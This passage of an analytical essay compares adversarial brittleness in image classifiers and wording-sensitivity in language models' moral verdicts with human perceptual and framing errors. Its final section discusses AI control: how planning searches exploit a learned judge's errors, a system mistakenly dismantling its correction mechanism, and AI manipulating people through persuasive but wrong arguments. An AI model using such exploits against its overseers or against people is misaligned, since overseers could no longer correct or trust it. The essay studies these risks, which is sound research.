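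This test is easier to pass than it looks, because the parameters of any two networks with the same design can be blended gradually from one to the other, even if one recognizes pandas and the other recognizes typefaces. To tell whether the networks differ only in degree, we need to check whether the behaviour we care about also changes gradually along the way, and whether all of it moves in the same direction.

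Adversarial training brings networks closer to people in the size of perturbation they can withstand, but Subramanian and colleagues found that it also widens their channels, which were already wider than people's. Of the 76 networks, the ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 1 had the widest channel. Those trained with budgets of 3 and 5 had channels no wider, so the widening evidently levels off.

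The gap in perturbation size also concerns only one kind of classifier error, in which a network distinguishes images that people treat as the same. A network can also fail to distinguish images that people would tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this second kind of error in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. To make a metamer for a network, the team started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's internal responses at a chosen layer matched its responses to a photograph. The network then gave both images the same label.

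If networks ignored only what people ignore, people would recognize the metamers. People did recognize metamers made from early layers. When the metamers came from the last layers of ten standard networks, people did little better than chance at choosing among 16 categories, and many of the images looked like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were no easier to recognize.

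Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize in every case, but never as easy as photographs. Among 25 robustified networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two networks with modified designs withstood attacks about equally well, but people recognized the metamers of one much better than those of the other. Feather and colleagues describe the result as a "qualitative gap" between networks and biological vision.

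I would be a little more cautious about the word "qualitative". Other networks also failed to recognize a standard network's metamers, so much of what each network ignores is peculiar to that network. People might have their own peculiarities. The team replies that better training reduces these peculiarities, so they aren't inevitable in a recognition system. That's true, but it doesn't show that people lack them. *MAME* describes a way to look for human metamers using feedback from participants.

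Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made the same kind of error easier to picture. Instead of a small change that alters the label, Borji looked for a large change that doesn't:

distance between x and x′ > ε, and the label of x′ = the label of x

On CIFAR-10 pictures, the search reached a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 16, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 74 grey levels. The objects become coloured noise, but the network still gives the original label with almost complete confidence. In a pilot with 260 judgements, five people tried to name the objects in the altered pictures.

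| ℓ2 size of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with changes found by the search | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People, with random noise of the same size | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

The network scored 100% throughout because Borji kept only the pictures on which its label didn't change. People didn't find the searched changes detectably harder or easier than random noise, though a test with five people couldn't have revealed a modest difference. Still, the pictures show that an image can lose nearly everything people need to recognize it while keeping everything one particular network needs. A second network still recognized 48.5% of the pictures at the largest perturbation size.

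Adversarial training offered no protection against the search, which succeeded just as often on a robustified network. This may be less bad than it sounds, because the comparison measured only whether the network's label stayed the same, not whether people could still recognize the pictures. The metamer experiments suggest that pictures made with a robustified network might well look more like the right object, but that would have to be tested by showing them to people.

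### Does crossing some size bring new behaviour?

So far, people's responses seem to change gradually as the perturbation grows, rather than switching suddenly to a different animal. In Borji's pilot, accuracy falls over several steps, and in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people chose the target category more and more often as the perturbation budget rose. However, averages can hide sudden changes in individual viewers. If viewers switch at different sizes, such as one at 6 and another at 12, the group's curve will look smooth.

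The strength of adversarial training is a more promising place to look for a difference in kind. In Gaziv and colleagues' study, perturbations from the networks trained with budgets of 3 and 10 steered people much better than those from the network trained with a budget of 1. Feather and colleagues' results also look like a step. Robustness correlated with how recognizable the metamers were across all their image networks (0.73), but mostly because networks with adversarial training differed as a group from networks without it.

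Perhaps at some point in training a network switches from relying mainly on patterns that people can't see to relying mainly on ones they can. That would be a superficial but important difference in kind. But three budgets are too few to distinguish an abrupt change from a steep but gradual one. Subramanian and colleagues saw a similar split between robust and non-robust networks and offered a more mundane explanation, which is that a strong attack leaves most networks' scores near the bottom of the curve, and only the robustified networks are on the part where it rises.

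Earlier claims about human thresholds are also a reason for caution. When a photograph is cropped to the smallest piece that people can still recognize, trimming it slightly further can make recognition collapse. Researchers had reported that networks showed no such sudden drop, but the difference disappeared when Funke and colleagues made the conditions for people and networks more equal.

### What each side has to add

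The best case for a difference in kind depends little on perturbation size. Networks can learn to classify photographs from patterns that are meaningless to people, and they can respond to a photograph and a field of static in the same way. Images that nearly all networks agree on are no easier for people to recognize than those they disagree on. Networks made more robust do better in some of these respects, but they depend on an even wider range of detail than standard networks.

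To get from there to a difference in concepts, we need the premise that a concept depends partly on the features someone uses to apply it. This can't be true of every feature. A birdwatcher may recognize a robin by its song and a geneticist by its DNA, yet they can still talk about robins with each other. People blind from birth have the concept of a panda without using any visual features. So anyone defending a difference in kind has to say which features matter. One reasonable proposal is that a system with the concept of a panda may use strange features but must be able to notice when there is plainly no panda in the picture. Standard networks seem to fail that requirement, and they would fail it however large their margins were.

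The best case for a difference of degree starts with robustified networks. Perturbations need to be only about twice as large to affect people as to affect these networks, and the same perturbation moves both towards the same answer. A series of intermediate networks connects robustified networks to standard ones. Standard networks also differ greatly from one another in the directions they are sensitive to. If that were enough for a difference in kind, we would have to say that each standard network has its own concept of a panda.

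This argument also requires the premise that being closer to people in perturbation size means being closer to them in whatever concepts consist of. The widening channels count against that premise, as does the lack of a clear link between robustness and recognizable metamers. When Darwin said that animals differ from us in degree, he meant that they have less of certain abilities. It is harder to say what networks have less of, because a network can move towards people on one scale and away from them on another. Anyone who calls the difference one of degree has to choose a scale, or combine several, and then explain why that scale measures concepts.

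## Small changes in text and in moral judgment

People also make the argument from brittleness about text. Many people now ask language models for moral advice, and if a model changes its verdict when someone merely rewords the question, one might conclude that it has no real concept of harm or fairness. A critic could again object that rewording sways people too, and a defender of the size disanalogy could again reply that people need a much bigger change in wording. That reply is weaker for text than for pictures, partly because it's hard to say what counts as a small change to a sentence.

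### What counts as a small edit

The simplest measure of a change in text is edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Like the image norms, it is easy to compute but does not account for how a reader perceives the change. We could instead measure how different two texts look, or how different their meanings are. A change that is small by one of these three measures is often large by another.

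| Change | Edit distance | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He should rob the store" → "He should not rob the store" | 4 | Slightly different | Reversed |
| "He should not rob the store" → "It would be wrong for him to steal from the shop" | Over 20 | Completely different | Nearly the same |
| "Traps to catch rats" → "traps to catch cats" | 1 | Slightly different | A different moral question |
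| The Latin "a" in "harm" → the Cyrillic "а" | 1 | Identical in most fonts | The same |
| "200 people will be saved" → "400 people will die" (out of 600) | 8 | Clearly different | Arguably the same |

A small enough perturbation can't change what a picture shows, but changing a single letter, the smallest possible edit to a text, can change its meaning, as when "rats" becomes "cats".

Limiting the change in meaning would make more sense, but meaning has no agreed scale, so researchers usually have someone check each rewording. A system can fail by changing its verdict when the meaning stays the same, as a network does with the altered panda. It can also fail by keeping its verdict when the meaning changes, which is more like a network's failure to tell a photograph from coloured static.

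### Framing effects in people

People make the first kind of error on a large scale. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose the certain option.

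Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although in both versions each programme saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to looking at two mountains from different places, where the one that seems taller may change with the viewer's position even though it shouldn't.

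Haste doesn't seem to explain the effect of wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering, while the text stayed on the screen, and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They spent about 77 seconds on the first problem, compared with 45 for the other half, but the wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects did no better than those who didn't.

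The order of questions matters too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants also rated versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In each version, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar, but another person dies as a result.

| How the one person dies | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track | 3.2 | 4.2 |
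| Someone opens a trapdoor under the person | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Someone pushes the person into its path | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the side-track case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Only the order of the questions changed, so the edit distance between the two versions of each question is zero.

The psychologist David Mandel has objected that the disease descriptions may not be equivalent. People could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain option would then save at least 200 people in the first version and at most 200 in the second, while the gamble would save 200 on average in both, so it would be sensible to switch.

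Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whenever people read it. But people's choices were closer to 50–50 on the second problem they saw, which used the opposite wording from the first. They also think experts would know that the numbers are exact. I find the first reply inconclusive, because having just read the opposite wording might prompt someone to take the number as exact. The second is stronger, though they accept that there may be other ways to defend the choices as rational.

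The parallel with pictures is also limited because either choice, the certain option or the gamble, is acceptable on its own. Any mistake lies in the inconsistency between the two choices, and since each student saw only one version, it shows up in the group rather than in any one person. The trolley ratings are a closer parallel to misclassification, because the raters were applying a moral concept to a case.

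### The same rewording for people and models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the first experiment had 285 American participants and the second had 474. A third experiment used everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

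The main test was to ask about an action and then about its opposite. For example, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One question asks whether you would leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you would stay on it. Someone who says "no" to the first should say "yes" to the second. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between the two ways of asking was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models, or two to seven times as large. The size disanalogy therefore holds on this test.

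The bias towards "no" seems to come from a late stage of training. In a fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues found it in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version before chatbot training. As with standard and robustified networks, a change in training accounts for much of the gap.

It may also have little to do with moral concepts. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. On Huang's scale, a model that answers "no" to everything scores −1 and a consistent model scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning mode off. By varying the order and labels of the answers, Huang traced −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to the order of the options, and found no clear preference for rejecting proposals as such.

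When the same models rated each course of action on a scale from −1 to 1, their ratings were fairly steady, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 across 24 ways of asking. The decisions they wrote in their own words mostly agreed with these ratings. In Firestone's terms, much of the inconsistency looks like a failure of performance, because the models' judgments were more stable than their yes-or-no answers suggested. But this wasn't true of every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost consistent on the simple test, but when the answers were just "A" and "B", it still favoured whichever one meant approval, by 0.42.

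People look worse on the disease problem. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested models on four problems of this type, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The table shows how often each group chose the certain option.

| | Described as saved | Described as lost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Tversky and Kahneman) | 72% | 22% | 50 |
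| Philosophers (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 68% | 21% | 47 |
| Other academics (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 57% | 17% | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |

The people fall within the range of the models, and one model was clearly less affected than the philosophers. The comparison is rough, because only one of the four problems given to the models is about human lives. Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students, who could read up to four cards with extra details before choosing. When they had read at most one card, the gap was 19 points. But the students always saw the outbreak and the fund described as gains, and the storm and the wildfire described as losses and placed last, so the topics or the order could partly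 explain the gap.

These models all answered without reasoning first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans. Chandramouli and Gernand report that the reasoning models in that study were largely insensitive to this kind of framing. If so, some models are more consistent than professional philosophers on the best-known framing test, though the test probably appears many times in the models' training data.

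Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested changes that might reasonably affect a verdict. In dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, they spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 points more willing to break the rule. The 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas shifted similarly, by 8 points for benefits, 11 for suffering and 12 for family.

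But people responded most to changes involving family and least to those involving benefits, while most models responded most to benefits. Even for GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with people relatively often on the original dilemmas, the correlation between its shifts and theirs was only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of change. Twenty dilemmas are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Still, the pattern resembles the finding that robustified networks can withstand perturbations nearly as large as people can, yet place the boundaries between categories differently than people do.

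### Edits that people would probably ignore

Some changes that affect models' moral judgments seem too trivial to affect people's. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' verdicts are highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold, because the presentation of the options confounded them.

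van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of changes on 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?". GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decided whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (asking again) | 8.3% |
| Removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one | 7.5% |
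| Adding a cue such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view or without the forum's style | 24.3% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |

Trivial edits to the story changed no more verdicts than asking the same question again. Moving the instructions changed far more, although it added no information about the case. The last two rows aren't quite comparable with the others, because they come from 100 dilemmas chosen to include equal numbers of each verdict, and so contain more of the verdicts that change easily.

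Nobody gave these versions to people, so the human figures could be higher than we'd expect. Point of view does affect people's moral judgments. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers judged moral scenarios differently depending on whether they or someone else was acting. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the effect was about as large as in non-philosophers but went in a different direction.

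### Close calls and clear cases

The best defense of the size disanalogy is that all these human errors concern close calls. Rewording may change people's judgments about trolley problems, but no rewording would persuade them that torturing a child for fun is fine. If rewording changes models' answers even in clear cases, that would be a more serious difference.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes MoralChoice, a collection of moral scenarios divided into 687 clear ones, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide.

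The trolley ratings fit the first half of the reply. The side-track case had the average rating closest to neutral, and that rating changed by one point when the case's position changed. The rating for pushing someone, which people condemned most, changed by only 0.3.

Models show a similar pattern, though. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. Rewording was also most likely to change a model's verdict on cases where it gave different answers when asked repeatedly. In one such case, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the man ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he had, three of the four blamed him.

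Verdicts that the narrator was at fault are an exception to this pattern. They seem clear, since they blame one person, but they changed 29.8% of the time, mostly when the point of view changed. Verdicts that blamed the other person may have been stable partly because they were the most common to begin with.

Huang's model of the answers helps to explain why errors cluster around close calls. It gives the probability of approving a course of action as

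p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's underlying view, from −1 to 1, m is the push from the wording, and s is how gradually the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Suppose that m and s are both 0.2. If θ is 0, a perfect tie, reversing the wording changes p from 27% to 73%. If θ is 0.8, it changes p only from 95% to 99%. The push is the same in both cases.

So people can give steady answers in clear cases and still be influenced by wording, just as unhurried people with low error rates could still have been influenced by perturbations. This doesn't refute the reply, but it means we should compare how wide the margins around clear cases are instead of assuming that people are immune.

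Some evidence suggests that models fail on clear cases, mostly by ignoring a change that matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small edits to moral scenarios and asked both people and models to rate the results. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models mostly rated the two as equally moral. The models also condemned setting traps for both rats and cats, while people saw a difference between the two.

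Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested the effect of adding the word "not", which reverses a statement's meaning. They asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" do something, and then whether they agreed that the person "should not". The 14 cases were dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Even in a hard case, anyone who has a view should agree with one statement and disagree with the other, so the two agreement rates should add up to about 100%.

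| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight American commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models answered almost as if the "not" weren't there. A respondent could reject both statements without contradicting themselves if they thought the action was allowed but not required. But human coders who read 198 of the responses found only one that took this view. They also found that nearly a third of the small models' responses gave reasons that contradicted the answer.

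The larger models were much more consistent overall, though not in every case. In the robbery dilemma, the American models agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store, but only 2% of the time that he shouldn't. Reasoning also helped. Across four wordings of each proposal, two of them more complicated, the largest swing averaged 47 points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points with it.

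The obvious experiment would give people and current models the same harmless rewordings of clear cases, but none of these studies did that. Cheung and colleagues, Huang, and Sauter and Schirmer all used dilemmas, and the study with the prisoners changed the meaning on purpose. Sauter and Schirmer cite earlier work in which models matched human preferences when there was little ambiguity, so I expect good models would do well. But these studies tried only a few rewordings of each case and didn't search for the one most likely to cause an error, which is more like testing an image classifier with random noise than attacking it.

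### From pixels to harm and fairness

Results about pixels are weak evidence about concepts like harm and fairness, because nobody can tell whether an act is unfair from its appearance alone. Two photographs of someone taking money from a till could be identical, though one shows a theft and the other shows the owner collecting the day's earnings. Even a network with perfect resistance to small pixel changes could not distinguish the two acts without information about who owned the money.

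The argument from brittleness is also weaker for moral concepts, because human errors there are much larger. Philosophers' choices shift by 47 points when "saved" becomes "die", even with the text in front of them and time to think, yet nobody concludes that they don't know what death or harm is. If that is right, a shift of the same size in a model can't by itself show that the model lacks those concepts.

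Failing to respond to a relevant change seems more damaging than responding to an irrelevant one. A judge who is a little harsher in the second case of the day still has a concept of justice, but one who sees no difference between freeing the innocent and freeing the guilty arguably doesn't. Looking for the smallest edit that changes the verdict would never reveal this second failure.

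## Why perturbation size matters when a system is optimized against

A network can share a concept with people and still be unsafe to optimize against. Optimizing against a network means searching for inputs it scores highly, whether the searcher is an attacker or an AI system looking for the best plan. If a network only labels photographs as they arrive, errors that are rare in testing will stay rare in use. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring option will tend to pick one the network overrates, if it can reach one. So perturbation size can matter a great deal in practice, even if it is weak evidence of whether the network shares a concept with people.

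### How a search finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 plans, and a network trained on people's ratings scores them. The network scores 9,999 of the plans correctly, all below 100, but gives the remaining plan 100 even though it is worthless. The system then carries out the plan with the highest score, which is the worthless one.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing an overrated plan |
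|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. Only the amount of searching changes.

This table assumes that the system tries plans at random. If it can follow the gradient of the judge's score, it may need far fewer tries, and the result depends on how far away the nearest overrated plan is. Suppose the system starts with an ordinary plan worth 10, and each unit of change allows a real improvement worth 1. Suppose also that the judge gives a score of 100 to a worthless plan whose distance from the starting plan equals the judge's margin. The table below shows what the chosen plan is really worth.

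| How far the search may move | Judge with a margin of 2 | Margin of 15 | Margin of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The margins are close to the thresholds for pictures in a standard network, a robustified network and people only to keep the numbers familiar. Nobody has measured such margins for plans.

The last two judges might have the same concept of a good plan and differ only by a factor of two in their margins. If a search can move 20 units, that difference determines whether it returns the best plan available or a worthless one. A judge that worked in a completely alien way but had a margin of 50 would pass every test in the table. People would be tempted to search further because, as the table shows, each extra step improves the plan until the search reaches the margin.

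Zack Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (April 2024) describes a real case of hidden errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, it made no mistakes on 10 million random test points. But its boundary was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network had to misclassify some points that the test had missed.

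### Yudkowsky and Christiano on removing the errors

In 2018, two AI safety researchers disagreed about whether training could remove errors like these. They were discussing Zhu (2018), *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which summarizes Paul Christiano's plan for building AI assistants that people can trust and correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that functions learned by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but on which the function departs from the labels people intended. He didn't expect anyone to have a competitive training method that avoided squiggles a powerful intelligence could find by the time people were trying to build general AI this way. He thought no amount of computing power the universe could supply would remove them on its own. But he said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow, the lead author of the panda paper, a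 billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.

Christiano replied that correctly classifying every perturbation of a natural picture probably takes a bigger network, and so more data, than correctly classifying most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a big enough network and enough data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

This disagreement was about what training could achieve, not whether the problem was already solved. Zhu's summary lists worst-case guarantees among the main open problems in Christiano's plan, and says that making networks robust to adversarial inputs might require substantial theoretical progress. Christiano also thought ordinary errors were manageable, because engineers can retrain a system when its inputs change. He thought the harder case was a system for which even a few errors are too many, such as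 one that mistakenly dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it.

Later results support the direction of Christiano's guess. According to *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI, larger models are somewhat more robust even without special training, and an attacker needs more computation to make the same gain against them. With adversarial training, robustness improved much more reliably with scale.

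But nobody has made neural networks fully robust, even for images, and the most robust networks still make many errors under attack. Yudkowsky's prediction is also hard to refute, because it concerns errors that a powerful intelligence could find. Even if today's attacks fail, a stronger one might succeed.

Davis thought the evidence favoured Christiano, but called it only "a clue" as seen by "inexpert eyes". Some of it came from an experiment by Madry and colleagues with a network adversarially trained on handwritten digits. The network's accuracy didn't fall sharply until the ℓ2 budget reached about 4, and by then the perturbations had become meaningful to people. They erased part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Davis also cited Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations made against robustified networks change what people see. Davis concluded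 that better, perhaps more resource-intensive, methods may eliminate squiggles, and that squiggles don't necessarily mean the whole approach of training networks by gradient descent is flawed.

This is a fair reading of the picture experiments, but they show only that the remaining errors become more like human errors. Madry and colleagues also warned that other kinds of attack could still fool their networks.

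### Does adversarial training only treat symptoms?

In a reply to Davis, the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that adversarial training makes a network rely less on certain features without fixing whatever led it to prefer them. In 2024, Stanislav Fort, who works on adversarial attacks, similarly argued that adversarial training corrects mistakes one at a time, and that there are too many possible images for this ever to be enough.

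The complaint that adversarial training treats only symptoms seems overstated. The training also helps with pictures the network has never seen, so it does more than patch individual mistakes. It also changes the appearance of the perturbations that still fool the network, which suggests that the network has come to rely on different features. However, the protection is strongest against the kind and size of perturbation used in training, so the complaint has some merit.

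Fort's alternative combined the outputs of many layers of a network that saw each picture at several resolutions, without adversarial training. *Varieties of Doom*, a November 2025 essay on the ways AI could go badly, cites this work as evidence that networks have humanlike concepts, because perturbing a picture to change the network's answer produced features that people could recognize. Jie Zhang and colleagues overcame most of the method's apparent robustness with attacks tailored to it. The recognizable features are still interesting, but the smallest perturbation found to change the network's answer depended on the attack used.

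Another commenter on Davis's essay thought that scale might fix the underlying preference for texture. When shape and texture conflict, a very large image network called ViT-22B classifies by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Dai wondered whether scale had caused this or engineers had aimed for it, and pointed out that getting this far had taken a decade or more. If the first very powerful systems learn slightly wrong values, a fix ten years later may not help.

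Dai's more serious objection is that adversarial training needs two things that are missing when the input is a plan. One is a limit on what the attacker may change. Attacks on pictures have such a limit, but an AI system trying to improve the world could change almost anything. The other is a correct label for each altered input. Engineers assume that a picture altered within the limit keeps its original label, but a small change to a business plan can turn a profit into a loss.

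Some participants in the discussion went further and doubted that categories like "profitable plan" have boundaries smooth enough for any classifier to be robust. Davis replied that some plans still do make money and others don't, and that the problem is our tools for approximating which ones do. Even if Davis is right, people would still have to label the altered plans, which is slow, and their judgments may have irregular boundaries too.

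### The worry in 2025 and 2026

*Varieties of Doom* distinguishes having a concept from withstanding optimization more clearly than the 2018 exchange did. It argues that the first general AI systems probably won't have alien concepts, because different networks trained on the same world tend to learn similar representations. But a system that plans by searching through possible actions needs some representation of its goal. The deeper it searches, the more it exploits incidental features of that representation, and enough searching can override an otherwise kind network. The essay proposes measuring how hard the system is optimizing and how much optimization the goal representation can withstand, then reducing the optimization before it reaches that limit, but says nobody has published a plausible plan for doing this.

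*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, from March 2026, applies the point to language models. It discusses Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and when they should defer to people. The essay accepts that such models show a nuanced understanding of human values, but doubts that their concepts match ours precisely enough to be "robust to optimization". Claude and people might agree about what is good in today's world but disagree about the results of a hard search for whatever seems best to Claude.

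The essay also gives evidence on the other side. Training a language model on another model's ratings sometimes works better than training it on human ratings. That would be hard to explain if the rating model had only a superficial grasp of what makes an answer good. This shows that learned judges can withstand the considerable optimization in ordinary training, but not how much more they could withstand.

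### Human judgment as a target

All of this treats human judgment as the standard, but a search could exploit human judgment too. Dai argued that we have no reason to expect human values to be free of the weaknesses of learned functions. Even a well-meaning AI system trying to work out what we most want could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to our values. It might offer us something more addictive than today's games and social media, or find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

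He also sees an imbalance between attack and defence. Someone who trains an AI system to manipulate people can easily measure its success by checking whether those people changed their minds. But a system that protects people has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to score how well it does this.

Sohl-Dickstein has a similar fear. He describes losing two hours to Twitter, whose algorithm only rearranges existing posts, and doubts that he could resist video, sound and text generated live from his online history. He presents the small perturbations that influence people's choices as a hint that such precise control of a brain is possible.

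The picture experiments are weak evidence for Dai's worry. The perturbations only slightly biased people's forced choices and didn't persuade them of anything. Fort doubts that any small change could make a person see a cat as a rocket, even if an attacker had complete access to the person's brain. Stronger evidence is that cults and conspiracy theories win people over without any such access, and that rewording a question can sway even philosophers.

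Unlike a standard image classifier, people can stop and reason when a conclusion feels wrong, and explicit reasoning has served them well in situations very unlike those in which it evolved. Dai accepts that this defence often works against other people but doubts that it would work against a much stronger search.

### What human approval can catch

Commenters drew opposite lessons from Guo and colleagues' monkey recordings. One lesson was that a machine could have a concept of "good" as robust as a person's. According to this argument, abstract concepts are probably about as robust as visual ones because the cortex has much the same structure throughout, and robustified networks already match monkeys in visual robustness. The other lesson was that robust alignment "doesn't even work on humans". If a superintelligent system arranged someone's surroundings to maximize activity in the brain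 areas that respond to virtue, the result would feel extremely virtuous to that person and perhaps to nobody else.

The two lessons are compatible, though both extrapolate from recordings at a few sites in one monkey. If a search can find errors in human judgment, a machine needn't be perfect to judge as well as a person. Those errors would also make a person's approval weaker evidence that a heavily optimized plan is good.

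Asking many people helps if their errors are independent. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* gives an example in which getting morality right takes 100 yes-or-no answers and each person gets each one wrong with probability 0.1. Only about one person in 38,000 would get all 100 right, but a majority vote among 15 people on each question would do so more than 99% of the time. But voting doesn't correct errors that most people share, and a search for plans that a majority will approve would select for those errors.

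The same goes for using people to check a network. A person easily catches a standard network's mistakes, but perturbations that fool a robustified network often fool people too. So as a network's judgments become more like people's, it should make fewer mistakes, but a human reviewer may miss a larger share of those that remain.

Judges that make errors may still be usable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) says that an AI system with the right goals isn't necessarily dangerous just because someone could exploit it, especially if it can repair itself. It favours alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components, but says these methods need more work. Limiting how far a system may search is one example, and in the table of plans it works perfectly as long as the limit is below the judge's margin. But a limit set just below the distance to the nearest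 known error could still be too high, since a closer error may exist.
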